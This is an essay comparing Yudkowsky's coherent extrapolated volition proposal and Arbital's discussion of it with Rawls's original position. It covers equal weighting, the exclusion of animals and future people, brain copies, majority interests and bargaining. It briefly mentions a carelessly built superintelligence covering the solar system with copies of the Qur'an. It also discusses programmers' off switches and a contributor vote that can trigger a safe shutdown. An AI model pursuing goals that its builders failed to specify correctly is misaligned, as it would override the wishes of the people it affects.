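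Arbital concedes that the scientists will find this easier before the AI has produced an answer, or if it never tells them the answer. Their agreement therefore depends partly on ignorance, as agreement does behind Rawls's veil. Extrapolated people would know much more than the scientists, and could often work out which court or voting rule would decide in their favour.

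## Equal inclusion and the impartiality of the designers

Coherence determines how the AI combines people's wishes, but not whose wishes it combines. Yudkowsky settles that before the extrapolation begins, by having the AI extrapolate the wishes of every living person and give each person the same weight. This rule is impartial in the plainest sense, but the designers choose it on everyone else's behalf and could choose another.

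### Why the programmers get no extra votes

Yudkowsky sees no reason why the technical skill needed to write a superintelligence's code should bring moral privileges. A surgeon who saves a politician's life does not get to decide how the politician votes. Yudkowsky calls the programmers "ordinary shmucks" and tells them to act as they would want someone else to act in their place.

One could agree with this and still want wiser people to count for more. Samantha Atkins, a reader, suggested to Yudkowsky that a rare individual's vision might be a better goal than everyone's combined wishes. He asked in reply how the AI would find such people. It should not look for those who think themselves wise. If the programmers gave it their own definition of wisdom, they would be "taking over the world by proxy". If everyone's extrapolated wishes decided who was wise, everyone would already have an equal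 say. He added that even the best people might not be good enough as they are, so the AI would have to extrapolate them too, and might as well extrapolate everyone.

That last step is weaker than the rest. A kind person might need only a little extrapolation to give good guidance, while a cruel person might never give it. But we would still have to trust somebody to choose the kind person.

Equal weighting also has the practical purpose of reducing conflict over who builds the first superintelligence. If that AI will serve its builders' values, everyone with different values has a reason to build one first or to stop the others. It matters much less who wins if every project would build the same AI. Yudkowsky jokes that the random numbers used to start the program might determine who becomes ruler of Australia, so he will roll thirteen dice to choose them and then auction the dice on eBay.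 Nobody would fight over the numbers, because nobody could tell which ones would favor them. But people in a country left out of the extrapolation would have a reason to fight, because they could see what they would lose.

Yudkowsky is less sure that equal weighting removes every reason to fight. He sets aside projects run by people who simply want the world for themselves, and projects too reckless to suspect that their own values are flawed. He doesn't know whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over, but he thinks that as long as they didn't know either, they could agree not to care. This is plausible for those projects, but the ones he sets aside are the most likely to fight.

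Arbital has a related argument about what people could agree on in advance. Alice and Bob expect their extrapolated wishes to differ. Alice wants the AI to follow hers, and she needs her neighbours' support. They have no reason to back her unless they think her wishes are closer to theirs than Bob's are, and if that is what they care about, they would do better to have their own wishes included. Extrapolating everyone is then the obvious Schelling point, an option that people settle on because it stands out. (The name comes from the economist Thomas Schelling.)

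This explains why nobody would agree to follow Alice alone, but not why Alice and most of her neighbours shouldn't agree to leave Bob out. The best answer is that a group which excludes Bob has to explain why it included some people and not others, and gives Bob a reason to fight.

### Dennis and the deleted name

Equal weighting might be no more than Yudkowsky's own idea of fairness. A man called Dennis, for example, might think fairness means that he should own the world outright, and object that CEV is unfair. Yudkowsky asks the person who raises this case what she would like him to do about it, rather than trying to persuade Dennis. She may give any advice she likes, but he will delete her own name from it before he reads it.

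1. The adviser may be completely selfish, in which case she would most like to say "Give the world to me".
2. Without her name, that advice does nothing for her.
3. She could advise him to give the world to anyone who demands it, but Dennis is the one demanding it.
4. So the best general advice she can give, even from selfishness, is to ignore such demands.

Yudkowsky says he has heard people protest on Dennis's behalf but never on their own behalf. Anyone who protested for themselves would have to propose a specific alternative and defend it against everyone else's objections.

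The argument rules out Dennis's position, but it falls well short of establishing equal weighting. A rich adviser who cannot ask for the world can still say "Count people in proportion to their wealth". Deleting her name would not change that advice, because her name does not appear in it.

Taken literally, the rule also has smaller gaps. It deletes only the adviser's own name, so she could ask him to give the world to her brother, or to the only left-handed violinist in Oslo, if that describes her. Rawls's generality constraint blocks both requests because it forbids all proper names and rigged descriptions. Yudkowsky would presumably block them too, since he asks for a general policy.

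### The al-Qaeda programmers

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. His short answer was that it would cover the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He expected almost anyone who built a superintelligence carelessly to fail in a similar way, and in 2004 he worried more about well-funded university researchers than about al-Qaeda programmers.

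He then imagines terrorists who are good enough to solve the technical problems. They still want to destroy Israel and the United States and to subordinate women to men. But they know they are not wise, and they are afraid of ruining the future of Islam by some mistake they cannot see. One of them suggests that they ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence, so that even he did not ruin that future, and then follow the same advice themselves.

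Another terrorist suggests telling the American to study the Qur'an and carry out what it says. A colleague points out that the American would never do it. They need advice that is general enough to correct a person's deepest errors and that he has some reason to accept. As a reason, they could point out that he would want them to follow the same advice.

Yudkowsky thinks they would tell the American to trust his extrapolated volition rather than his present self. They would still fear that his errors went too deep, so they would also tell him to include other people. They would prefer that he include only Muslims, but he would refuse, so they would tell him to include the whole world. If they followed their own advice, they would have to include America and Israel.

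The thought experiment rules out any advice that would harm the advisers if their enemies took it. This goes further than deleting names, because "Include only your own side" contains no name. Each side would gladly follow that advice but would not want the other side to.

Advisers could still give advice that would help them no matter who followed it. If Muslims had more children than other people, the terrorists could advise everyone to weight parents by the size of their families. The American would object and might propose weighting people by wealth instead. Equal weighting is then one compromise among several, although its simplicity gives it an advantage.

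### A thinner veil

Yudkowsky's imagined terrorists also have to decide how far the AI should extrapolate people. They reason that only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, so a short extrapolation might not favour Islam. They recommend a medium distance, which they think is far enough for everyone to see the light of Islam, even against people's muddled short-distance opposition. Neither they nor Yudkowsky know what to say about long distance, so the terrorists leave that to the medium-distance volitions.

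So the terrorists choose a setting because they expect it to favour their faith. The table compares the restrictions that Yudkowsky and Rawls place on such reasoning.

| What an adviser would like to propose | Deleting her own name | Rawls's generality constraint | The full veil of ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the world to her | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Give the world to the only left-handed violinist in Oslo, who is her | Lets it through | Blocks it | Blocks it |
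| Count people by wealth, because she is rich | Lets it through | Lets it through | Removes her reason |
| Extrapolate to medium distance, because that will favour her faith | Lets it through | Lets it through | Removes her reason |

Someone behind the full veil could still choose a medium extrapolation distance, perhaps because she thinks a short one leaves too many prejudices in place and a long one produces wishes nobody can understand. But she could not choose it for the sake of her faith, because she would not know which faith she held.

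One defence of the thinner veil is that a biased choice works only if the prediction behind it is right. If the terrorists are wrong about where reflection leads, choosing medium distance does not help Islam. But some groups can predict the effects of reflection quite well. A sect that loses half its young people when they go to university has good evidence that education weakens its hold. If its members wrote the AI, they would prefer a very short extrapolation, and they would probably be right that this favoured the sect.

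The agreement between the terrorists and the American is also fragile, because each expects reflection to prove him right. Yudkowsky considers having a Last Judge check the outcome before the AI acts, and he would advise the terrorists to surround any such check with safeguards. He wants them to go on expecting Islam to triumph, because they might be tempted to meddle if they found out that everybody ends up an atheist. Rawls's parties do not know how they will fare, whereas at least one side in Yudkowsky's story must be wrong about it.

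One advantage of the thinner veil is that believers can reason from their faith. Rawls asks them to set it aside, which many refuse to do, but Yudkowsky lets the terrorists keep theirs. They only need to suspect that they have misunderstood something and notice that their enemies could be in the same position. A devout person can do both without thinking any less of his religion.

### Rival weightings

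A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that equal weighting stands out as much as its supporters think. The commenter imagines five people who each favor a different rule. One wants equal weight for each living person, and another wants it for every creature that the AI can plausibly extrapolate. A rich woman wants weight to follow people's present influence. An old-fashioned man wants equal weight for every human who has ever lived, and a woman with many children wants to include the people who would have existed in future generations. The commenter says these are a tiny fraction of the plausible rules, and that people could argue for any of them.

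The landowner, the craftsman and the labourer could have the same argument. They receive 100, 20 and 10 respectively when the owners keep the rent. Suppose they have one, three and six children.

| Rule | Landowner's share of the weight | Craftsman's share | Labourer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Weight by income | 77% | 15% | 8% |
| Weight by number of children | 10% | 30% | 60% |

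Each man has his greatest weight under a different rule, and whichever rule the men use to choose among the rules, they choose that same rule. If each man has one vote, equal weight beats income because the craftsman and the labourer prefer it, and it beats number of children because the landowner and the craftsman prefer it. But this vote already gives the men equal weight. If votes are weighted by income, the landowner decides alone and chooses income. If they are weighted by number of children, the labourer decides alone and chooses children.

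This matters for CEV because Yudkowsky relies on people to correct the designers' mistakes by rewriting the first procedure, and the people who would have to correct a mistaken weighting might be the ones who gain from it. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting points might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard. He finds this acceptable as long as people end up somewhere good, but someone whom the first procedure left out might strongly object.

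Arbital justifies leaving animals out of the extrapolation by the hope that any mistake will be corrected later. If everyone would care about animals after thinking it over, people's extrapolated wishes will protect animals. If not, including animals from the start might build in an error. The article acknowledges that the project's first contributors could use the same argument to leave out the rest of humanity, extrapolating only themselves and letting their own extrapolated wishes decide whether to include anybody else.

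The coherent extrapolated volition proposal justifies including living people but not animals on the grounds that people might oppose a project that ignored them, whereas animals neither sponsor it nor get angry. It leaves out the dead for a similar reason. Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, cannot object to being excluded. The AI could still include him if most people's extrapolated wishes favoured it.

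No one represents future people either, although Yudkowsky cares a great deal about them. He thinks there may be trillions or more of them, and that together they might seem to far outweigh the living. But he also thinks that some of the key decisions rightly belong to the living, because the future will grow out of today's people, and that later generations should be able to reconsider those decisions. Future people are therefore protected only by living people's concern for them. Rawls's parties do not know which generation they belong to, so, apart from the exception over saving, they have a reason of their own to protect other generations.

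Equal weight does not guarantee equal influence, even among the people whose preferences count. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* examines an AI that knows exactly what each person wants, rescales utilities so that everyone's vary by the same amount, and maximizes the sum. This rescaling favours people with "spiky" preferences, who care enormously about a few outcomes and little about the rest.

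For example, imagine 101 possible outcomes and rescale each person's utilities to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A man who cares about a single outcome gets a utility of 10 from it and −0.1 from each of the others. His neighbours like about half the outcomes and dislike the rest, so they get about 1 or −1 from each. If five of them dislike the outcome he wants and agree on another, his outcome scores about 10 − 5 = 5 and theirs about 5 − 0.1 = 4.9, so the AI chooses his. If a sixth neighbour sided with the five, the AI would choose theirs.

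Yudkowsky also lets stronger wishes count for more, though he did not propose this formula. That seems right when one person needs a medicine that others would merely like to have. It also means that people with equal weight can affect the result very unequally, and that a fanatic may affect it more than most people do.

### Fairness or power

Arbital's reason for leaving out animals suggests a less flattering reading of equal inclusion, which some of CEV's defenders accept. In their view, a person who cares about others does not need an AI that follows everyone's wishes, because an AI that followed only hers would look after other people exactly as much as she wanted. She includes them because they also have some control over what happens and would resist an AI built only for her. Inclusion is then a treaty between people who could cause each other trouble, and it implies nothing about who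 matters morally.

Arbital does not entirely fit this reading, because it also includes young children and uncontacted tribes, who cannot support or oppose anything. It gives four reasons: ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead, these people will live in the future the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence, and including them keeps the boundary simple. The third reason is about the relatives' power, and the fourth is that simplicity helps people reach agreement. The first two are about fairness, and both could also apply to animals.

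The article also raises the concern that extrapolated animals might outvote humans and choose to become god-emperors ruling over other suffering animals. The concern is reasonable, but acting on it would exclude a group because of what its members might want, and people have excluded other people on the same grounds.

Giving infants equal weight also leaves open how the AI should extrapolate them. Yudkowsky points out that nothing in a six-month-old's mind aims at becoming an adult, and that genes and parents direct that development. If an AI took the infant's mind alone and made it cleverer, the result might not be recognizably human. He would let most people's extrapolated wishes determine how children should grow up, so adults would influence how the infant's equal share is used.

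If people are included because of their power, it is hard to see why their shares should be equal. The Arbital commenter argues that someone who wanted to prevent conflict would give each person enough influence to make fighting pointless. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of many people, including almost every researcher, investor and regulator, and they are best placed to prevent the agreement.

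The incentive to race can be large. Suppose a country has 4 per cent of the world's people, and its leaders think a race to build the AI has an even chance of ending in disaster for everyone. If it doesn't, they think they have a one in three chance of winning and controlling the future. Racing gives them an expected share of control of ½ × ⅓, or about 17 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if they agree to equal weights. Leaders who value control in proportion to its size would race, but leaders who mainly want their citizens to live long and comfortable lives would not, since 4 per cent of a very rich future would be plenty and the race might kill them all.

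Supporters of equal weights can reply that a complicated formula would be harder for suspicious governments to check and would take longer to negotiate, and that somebody may start the race in the meantime. This is a good reason to prefer a simple rule, but several rules are simple. "One person, one vote" stands out today partly because most people already think it fair. In the England of 1800, "one vote for each man of property" would have stood out to negotiators. So the argument that equal weights are the obvious point of agreement depends on a belief in equality that has to come from somewhere else.

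### Copies

If engineers learn to scan a human brain and run it on a computer, and CEV counts the result as a person, a man who wants more than his share of influence could copy himself before the AI starts counting. A trillion copies would leave the eight billion other people with less than 1 per cent of the weight between them. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay were discussing this trick by 2010. The copies would not need much storage, since a trillion identical files can be compressed to little more than the size of one. If the AI counted identical copies as one person, he could give each a slightly different experience first.

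If the AI counted very similar minds as a single voter, any large group of people who were brought up alike would also lose influence, and eccentrics would gain it. Weighting each mind by how much experience it has had, or by how fast it runs, would give slow copies less influence but would still favour whoever owned the most computers.

The designers could also count only people who were alive on some past date, before anyone could make copies. This would stop people from gaining influence by copying, but the designers would have to defend the date, because different birth rates also change each group's share of the population, only more slowly. A list from 2000 would favour families and nations that had grown quickly in the century before, and a list from 1900 would favour those that had grown quickly before that. Another suggestion is to count every human who could possibly exist. The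 designers would then have to define "human" precisely enough to distinguish human minds from all other possible minds, and whoever wrote the definition could choose the result.

The past date seems the best of these. It is arbitrary, but if the designers fixed it early enough, they would find it hard to predict whom it favoured, much as nobody can predict the effect of Yudkowsky's dice. It would leave out anyone born after it, including the youngest children when the AI starts, unless the designers counted later births and excluded only copies, in which case they would need a rule for telling a copy from a child.

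An egoist would also gain less from copying himself than a zealot would. If every copy of the egoist wanted to rule the world himself, there would be a trillion opposing claims that, judging by Yudkowsky's comparison with laser light, would cancel, whereas the wishes of the zealot's copies would add up if they all wanted the world to adopt their religion.

The same trick would have no effect in Rawls's original position, because the parties all reason alike and adding more of them would not change their choice. It would affect Harsanyi's version of the veil, where the chooser has an equal chance of being any person who exists. If a trillion of those people are copies of one man, she will almost certainly turn out to be a copy, so she will choose a society that suits him. Rawls's parties don't assign such probabilities. They compare social positions without counting how many people occupy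 each, so filling one position with a trillion copies would not change which principles they chose.

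## Interests shared by a majority or by all

Giving everyone equal weight protects people from a lone egoist, because everybody else's wishes count against his. It protects them much less from an interest that most of the voters share. If all the voters share an interest in exploiting people who have no vote, equal weight does not protect the victims. Rawls's veil has a related weakness, because it hides the parties' differences but not what they know they have in common.

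### Ten people and three arrangements

Suppose ten people have to choose among three ways of running their village. The numbers measure how well each person's life would go.

| Arrangement | Who gets what | Total | Average | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | All ten get 6 | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| M | Six get 10, four get 1 | 64 | 6.4 | 1 |
| D | One gets 50, nine get 0 | 50 | 5 | 0 |

Behind Rawls's veil, nobody can aim for D, because nobody knows who would get the 50. A party who follows the maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst outcome, chooses E. A party who assumes an equal chance of being any of the ten people, as Harsanyi's chooser does, chooses M, because its average of 6.4 is more than 6.

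The second result depends on what the numbers measure. Rawls remarks in section 27 that strong aversion to risk brings average utility close to his own view. If the numbers were incomes, and a cautious party valued each income at its square root, E would be worth about 2.4 to her and M about 2.3, so she too would choose E.

CEV has no veil of ignorance. Suppose each of the ten people knows who they are, cares only about themselves, and supports or opposes a change from E in proportion to how much they would gain or lose. An AI that subtracted opposition from support would get these results.

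| Proposed change | Support | Opposition | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| D instead of E | 1 × 44 = 44 | 9 × 6 = 54 | −10 |
| M instead of E | 6 × 4 = 24 | 4 × 5 = 20 | +4 |

D fails, although a would-be dictator who stood to get 61 would succeed. M wins unless opposition counts more than 1.2 times as much as support. Yudkowsky's original rule that coherence should be easier to counter than to create might have blocked M, but he later made that rule optional.

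The six need more than selfishness to win, because any six of the ten could propose an arrangement like M for themselves. There are 210 such groups. Each group's arrangement beats E by 4 but ties with the others, so an AI that considered them all would have no reason to pick one. In real societies, a shared trait such as a language or a religion usually distinguishes one majority from the others, and legislators can write a law that favours everyone who has it.

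### Kinder villagers

Making the ten villagers kinder does not necessarily help the four who lose from M. Suppose each villager gives every other person's good some fraction of the weight they give their own. Each of the six gains 4 from M, and the gains and losses of the other nine cancel out, so she supports M with a strength of 4 however kind she is. Each of the four loses 5, but the other nine gain a net 9, so his opposition weakens as he becomes kinder.

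| Weight given to each other person's good | Support from the six | Opposition from the four | How many times as much opposition must count to block M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 20 | 1.2 |
| A quarter of one's own | 24 | 11 | 2.2 |
| Half of one's own | 24 | 2 | 12 |

Counting opposition double would protect the four in a village of egoists, but not in a village where people gave each other's welfare a quarter of the weight they gave their own. Once that weight passes five ninths, the four also want M, and perfect altruists who add up everyone's welfare choose it unanimously.

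If all ten were instead altruists who cared most about whoever was worst off, they would choose E, also unanimously. Either choice would be fully coherent, so the AI would act on whichever kind of altruism extrapolation happened to produce.

### Bad results without capture

M can be chosen without anyone controlling the procedure for their own benefit, even though it leaves four people with very little. Harsanyi's chooser picks M without knowing whether she is one of the six people it favors, so she cannot be serving their interest in particular. If everyone is an altruist who adds up welfare, the four also vote for M.

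The selfish villagers are a harder case, because the six do get M by pursuing what is good for them. But the AI gave everyone's gains and losses the same weight, so the totals would have been the same if one of the six had exchanged places with one of the four. The four can fairly object to adding up gains and losses in this way, as Rawls objects to utilitarianism and Scanlon to Harsanyi, but they can't complain that the AI counted their interests for less because they were theirs.

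The six would capture the procedure if they changed it to suit themselves. Knowing that they were the majority, they might insist that opposition count no more than support, or get the AI to stop counting the four altogether. The veil prevents both, but ruling out M takes the maximin rule or something like it, so the veil alone does not protect minorities.

### The 80 per cent and the 20 per cent

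Yudkowsky worried about a majority of this kind. He imagined a case in which only a fifth of humanity cares about kindness. He expected ordinary selfishness to keep the other 80 per cent from voting themselves into hell, but not from outvoting the kind minority and letting people torture artificial minds, which would have no vote.

Yudkowsky says that the 80 per cent might also rewrite the initial dynamic to include only themselves, or make sure that the 20 per cent grew up selfish too. Both would be capture, even though the second would end the opposition without taking away anybody's vote.

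He concedes that CEV as he describes it allows all this, but he refuses to add a rule against it. A rule would complicate the design, making a mistake more likely, and might forbid something that would turn out to be sensible. He also thinks the programmers would be ashamed to learn that humankind would have grown kinder without their meddling. He sees little point in using CEV if they are going to adjust it until it gives the answer they want.

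The programmers may still refuse to go ahead. In Yudkowsky's words, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If they do not want to take part in what the AI is about to do, they can shut it down, vote as a team on whether to do so, or leave the decision to someone they appoint. Afterwards they could extrapolate something other than actual humankind, such as an idealized generic human with a push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilization of unusually nice people. Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future. (One bit is the information in a single yes-or-no answer, and choosing among three options takes about 1.6.)

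People who can only switch an AI off have much less power than people who can direct it, but they are still deciding for everyone else. Yudkowsky's substitutes for actual humankind also abandon equal weighting. Using the wishes of a generic human gives no weight to any individual's wishes, and whoever chose the nice people for the imaginary civilization would be using their own idea of niceness.

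### A bill of rights

Christian Rovner, one of the essay's early readers, told Yudkowsky that the 80 per cent case made him uncomfortable. Yudkowsky replied that Rovner believed some things were wrong regardless of what anyone thought, whereas CEV put them to a vote. But an AI can learn which rights are inalienable only from the people who believe in them. If a small minority believes in a right and everyone else disagrees, building that right into the AI would give the minority power over the rest.

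Rovner answered that he wanted the minority to have power only over themselves. Yudkowsky considers a similar design, in which the AI would follow each person's extrapolated wishes separately. He thinks it might be a good place to end up, but he rejects it as a starting point because it would be permanent. People who decide together can later choose to decide separately, but under this design they would have no way to rewrite the rules that govern all of them. The programmers would have to settle permanently what counts as an individual and how far one person may affect another without consent. Yudkowsky had once thought that nobody should ever do this, but he was no longer sure.

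Yudkowsky guesses that whatever replaces the initial dynamic will include a bill of rights, perhaps one that binds all later generations. He won't write it himself because he expects he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

Rawls argues for the opposite course in section 26. Utilitarians usually argue that their principle would not permit slavery because, given what people are like, slavery does not produce the most happiness. Rawls thinks the parties would rather secure their liberties directly than let them depend on uncertain calculations. He also sees a benefit in citizens telling one another, once and for all, that they would not want things to be otherwise even if the calculations always favoured liberty.

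This disagreement is partly about who would write the bill of rights. Rawls's parties choose rights without knowing whether they belong to a majority or a minority, but Yudkowsky's programmers would know who they were. Yudkowsky's reluctance makes sense for a long list of rights, but it is less convincing for a single rule that nobody may lose their vote while people are rewriting the procedure, because such a rule says almost nothing about how people should live. It would also protect the process that Yudkowsky relies on to correct his other mistakes. The rule would not stop the six villagers from getting M, and it would not help artificial minds.

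### Arbital's repair

Arbital's "selfish bastards" problem is a worse version of the 80 per cent case. In it, 90 per cent of people, after any reasonable extrapolation, want a world where they have rights but may own artificial people as slaves. They would enjoy being god-emperors so much that the minority could not stop them even by using all its influence on this one question.

Arbital argues that the usual reasons for sharing control would then fail. The people running the project could not claim to be fair to everyone, because the slaves are people too. They would not be protecting an agreement with the 90 per cent, who did nothing to support the project. They could not be deferring to a wiser judgment, since they would still find the result abhorrent after reflection. And the minority's strong feelings, which might otherwise have blocked the majority, would not be enough to do so.

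Arbital therefore suggests a procedure with two checks.

1. The AI works out everyone's CEV as if nobody were going to check it.
2. It then works out the CEV of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed.
3. The contributors' CEV votes for or against everyone's CEV, without being able to amend it. If the vote is in favour, the AI runs everyone's CEV.
4. If the vote is against, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but discards those parts of people's decision-making that would act without any concern for others if they had unchecked power.
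5. The contributors' CEV votes on this fallback, and if the vote is in favour, the AI runs it.
6. If the vote is against, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

The AI would remove any worry about being checked from the people it extrapolates, so that the prospect of the vote could not influence what they want. It would also ignore any thought the contributors had that they might do better under the fallback, because they are supposed to judge only whether everyone's CEV is too horrible to allow.

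### What the repair costs

Slaves who do not exist yet cannot vote against slavery, so if the voters do not care about them, somebody else has to represent them. That is a good reason to have some check on the vote, but Arbital's version makes the process somewhat less impartial.

The contributors' vote gives some people's judgment more weight because of who they are and what they gave. The contributors would presumably be mostly engineers, investors and officials from a few rich countries. Suppose the CEV of everyone in the village of ten is M. If the six funded the AI, they would approve M, but if the four funded it, they might well reject M. The ten people's wishes are the same in both cases, yet the four can escape M only if they paid for the AI.

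Contributors have little freedom, since they can bring about only one of three outcomes: everyone's CEV, the fallback or a shutdown. This is the same 1.6 bits that Yudkowsky would allow his programmers. But the three outcomes may be extremely different, and one vote can deny eight billion people something they agreed on. Removing strategic thoughts also does not make the contributors neutral. If most of them belonged to one faith and everyone's CEV turned out to be atheist, they might sincerely find that result too horrible to allow.

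The fallback's filter is more impartial than the vote because it applies one test to everybody, contributors included, and discards wishes for their content, regardless of whose they are. Arbital defends the filter by imagining that Alice, who would ignore everyone else if she had power, demands that others include her out of altruism. Alice has no grounds for complaint if they refuse, because they would be treating her no worse than she would treat them.

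The argument answers Alice, but someone else might complain for her. Suppose her brother would care about everyone if he had power, and he thinks that even selfish people should have a say. He can object without contradicting himself. In a similar case in section 35, Rawls says that an intolerant sect has no title to complain if others refuse to tolerate it, but that they may restrict its freedom only if they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. Arbital's procedure has a comparable safeguard, because the AI uses the filter only after the contributors have rejected everyone's CEV.

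The filter may also discard the wrong wishes. It removes an egoist's indifference to others, but it would probably keep the wishes of a missionary who would convert the world by force out of deep concern for other people's souls. It might also keep those of the six villagers, if they cared about the four a quarter as much as about themselves. Some people who behave decently now might stop caring about others if nobody could check them. The AI would discard part of what they want because of something they will never have the chance to do. If there were many such people, the fallback would represent far fewer wishes than its name suggests.

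### Parties who refuse to save

In Rawls's theory, later generations are victims who are absent from the choice in much the same way as the slaves. The parties in the original position do not know which generation they belong to, but they know they all belong to the same one. In section 44, Rawls asks how much they would agree to save for later generations, counting factories, knowledge and culture as savings. Without some change to their situation, they would agree to save nothing.

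Suppose each person has 10 units of some good in a generation that neither inherits savings nor saves. A generation that saves gives up 2 units per person, and the next generation gains 5 per person.

| | Earlier generation saved | Earlier generation did not save |
|---|---|---|
| The parties save | 13 | 8 |
| The parties do not save | 15 | 10 |

The parties cannot change what their predecessors did, and they do better by not saving whether or not their predecessors saved. They all know this, and because they are mutually disinterested, they have no reason to care about later generations. They would unanimously agree that nobody has a duty to save. Each generation would then have 10, although every generation except the first could have had 13.

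The veil fails here because parties who know they are contemporaries can favour their own generation whatever century they live in.

In section 22, Rawls declines to solve the problem by stipulating that the parties have duties to their descendants, because he wants to derive duties of justice rather than assume them. He also rejects an assembly of everyone who will ever live, because it would stretch the imagination too far to guide anyone's judgment. Instead, he makes two changes. The parties now represent family lines and care about at least their nearer descendants, and they must choose a principle that they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

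Caring about descendants introduces a little of the benevolence Rawls had hoped to do without, and it protects only the generations people care about. Parties who loved their children and grandchildren might still bury poisonous waste in containers that would last 300 years. The condition about earlier generations would rule this out, since nobody would want their ancestors to have buried waste that was about to leak. In the example, it also rules out "never save", because the parties would not want their predecessors to have followed that principle, so they are left comparing 13 with 10. In his later books Rawls kept this condition and no longer relied on affection between generations.

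The parties then draw up a schedule of saving rates for different levels of wealth. They ask what they could fairly expect from their parents and what they would be willing to do for their children. Poor societies save less and richer ones more. The duty to add to savings ends once a society has what it needs to keep its institutions just, which Rawls does not think requires great wealth. He also argues, in section 45, that the parties would not give a generation less weight for living later, because that would let the living exploit their position in time.

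CEV also relies on living people's concern for later generations, but one of Arbital's arguments for it closely resembles Rawls's condition. In it, the ancient Greeks build a superintelligence and tell it to bring about glorious deaths in battle. We would want them to have used a procedure that could correct their values, so we should use one ourselves. The argument gives today's designers a reason not to lock in their own values, but it gives future people no weight in the procedure. If living people's extrapolated wishes all favored using up the world's resources, nobody's wishes would count against it.

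### Prejudices that everyone shares

Amartya Sen argues in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that Rawls's original position is open to another kind of shared bias. He distinguishes closed impartiality, which considers only the views of a society's own members, from open impartiality, which also considers those of outsiders. Sen thinks the veil is very effective at removing the personal interests of people within the group, but that it lacks any procedure for examining the values the whole group takes for granted.

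Sen gives the extreme example of the Taliban, who insisted before the American invasion of Afghanistan that only Islamic clerics committed to sharia should try Osama bin Laden. They did not ask the clerics to do him any favours, so they accepted the need for impartiality, at least in principle. But everyone on the court would have shared one religious code, and nobody would have questioned it.

Sen takes his remedy from Adam Smith, whose impartial spectator need not belong to the society being judged. Sen uses the spectator to bring in distant points of view, not to add up satisfactions as Rawls's sympathetic spectator does. Smith's example was infanticide in ancient Athens. Even Plato and Aristotle supported it, and they were unfamiliar with societies that managed well without it. An outsider would not have had the authority to overrule the Athenians, but could have made them doubt that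 the practice was necessary.

The parties do not know their society's culture or their own idea of a good life, so a prejudice would most likely get past the veil through the general facts they are allowed to keep. Suppose a country has never allowed women to study medicine, and everyone there concludes that women cannot be doctors. A citizen who tries to reason as the parties would may treat this as a law of psychology. She does not know whether she is a man or a woman, but she might still agree to exclude women from medical schools because she thinks it would spare patients from bad doctors.

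Rawls can reply that the parties' general beliefs have to be true, as he says in section 26, so the parties would not make this mistake. But people have to use their own beliefs to work out what the parties would choose, and if everyone in the country shares a false belief, nobody there will correct it. Checking a principle for names and suspiciously exact descriptions doesn't help either, because the mistake concerns half of humanity.

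Elmore (2025), in *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality*, defends Rawls against Sen by arguing that Rawls's theory has plenty of room for open impartiality. He points to how the original position works in public reason and to reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of principles and considered judgments. For instance, a citizen of the country without women doctors could read about hospitals abroad and revise her beliefs before taking up the original position. But Sen already concedes that reflective equilibrium lacks the restriction he objects to. He objects to the original position itself, which would work just as smoothly if she had never heard of those hospitals.

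Sen's other worry, about interests, resembles the savings problem. In *Justice across Borders*, Sen says that when *A Theory of Justice* first appeared, he took the original position to include everyone in the world. Rawls intended a separate one for each country, so the parties know that they are fellow citizens, just as they know that they are contemporaries. Suppose their country lies upstream on a river that another country drinks from. The parties have a self-interested reason to forbid polluting a neighbour's well, since any of them might be the neighbour, but they have no such reason to forbid polluting the river, since they all know that they don't live downstream.

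Rawls at first sets this problem aside by supposing that the society has no relations with others. He later imagines a second original position, in which representatives of whole peoples agree on how to treat one another. Sen thinks this leaves out too much, because a doctor may owe something to a foreign patient, and a feminist in America may feel bound to help women in Sudan, without either acting for a nation. Some of Rawls's followers, including Thomas Pogge, would instead put everyone in the world into one original position. Sen doubts this would work without global institutions to carry out its decisions.

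A single original position for the whole world would still need a fixed membership. Sen's *The Idea of Justice* compares two sets of institutions, one leading to a population of five million and the other to six million. If the extra million take part in the choice and the parties choose the smaller population, people who never exist will have helped to decide. If they do not take part and the parties choose the larger population, a million people will live under principles that nobody chose on their behalf. Rawls can reply that the parties compare social positions, not individual people, so adding a million people need not change their reasoning. Sen replies that this works only if population size does not affect how a society can organize itself, and if different groups of people would have the same priorities. His objection seems strongest where the parties have to choose a population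 policy, because they are then deciding how many people there will be.

CEV can overcome local prejudice better than a national original position can, because it includes the living people of every country. The AI would also tell the citizens of the country without women doctors that women practise medicine elsewhere, which would remove any prejudice that rested only on a false belief. An interest that nearly everyone alive shares is harder to remove. Nearly all humans benefit from their power over animals, for example, and chimpanzees have no vote. CEV would leave chimpanzees in cages if knowing more about them did not make people want to free them. Rawls's parties would not protect chimpanzees any better, because the parties know that they are human.

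## Threats and bargaining power

A group too small to outvote the others can sometimes still get its way by making them afraid to refuse its terms. A party has a threat advantage when it gets better terms because it can make the others worse off if they fail to agree. In section 23 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls denies that "to each according to his threat advantage" is a conception of justice at all.

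### The trumpeter and the pianist

Rawls takes his example from *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), a lecture by the British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite. Matthew plays the trumpet and Luke plays the piano in neighbouring flats, and both are free to play only during the same hour each evening. Each would most like to play alone. Luke prefers silence to both instruments playing at once, while Matthew prefers the reverse. Matthew can therefore threaten to play every evening whatever Luke does, and Luke has no equally good threat. Braithwaite calculated that a fair division would give Matthew 26 evenings to Luke's 17.

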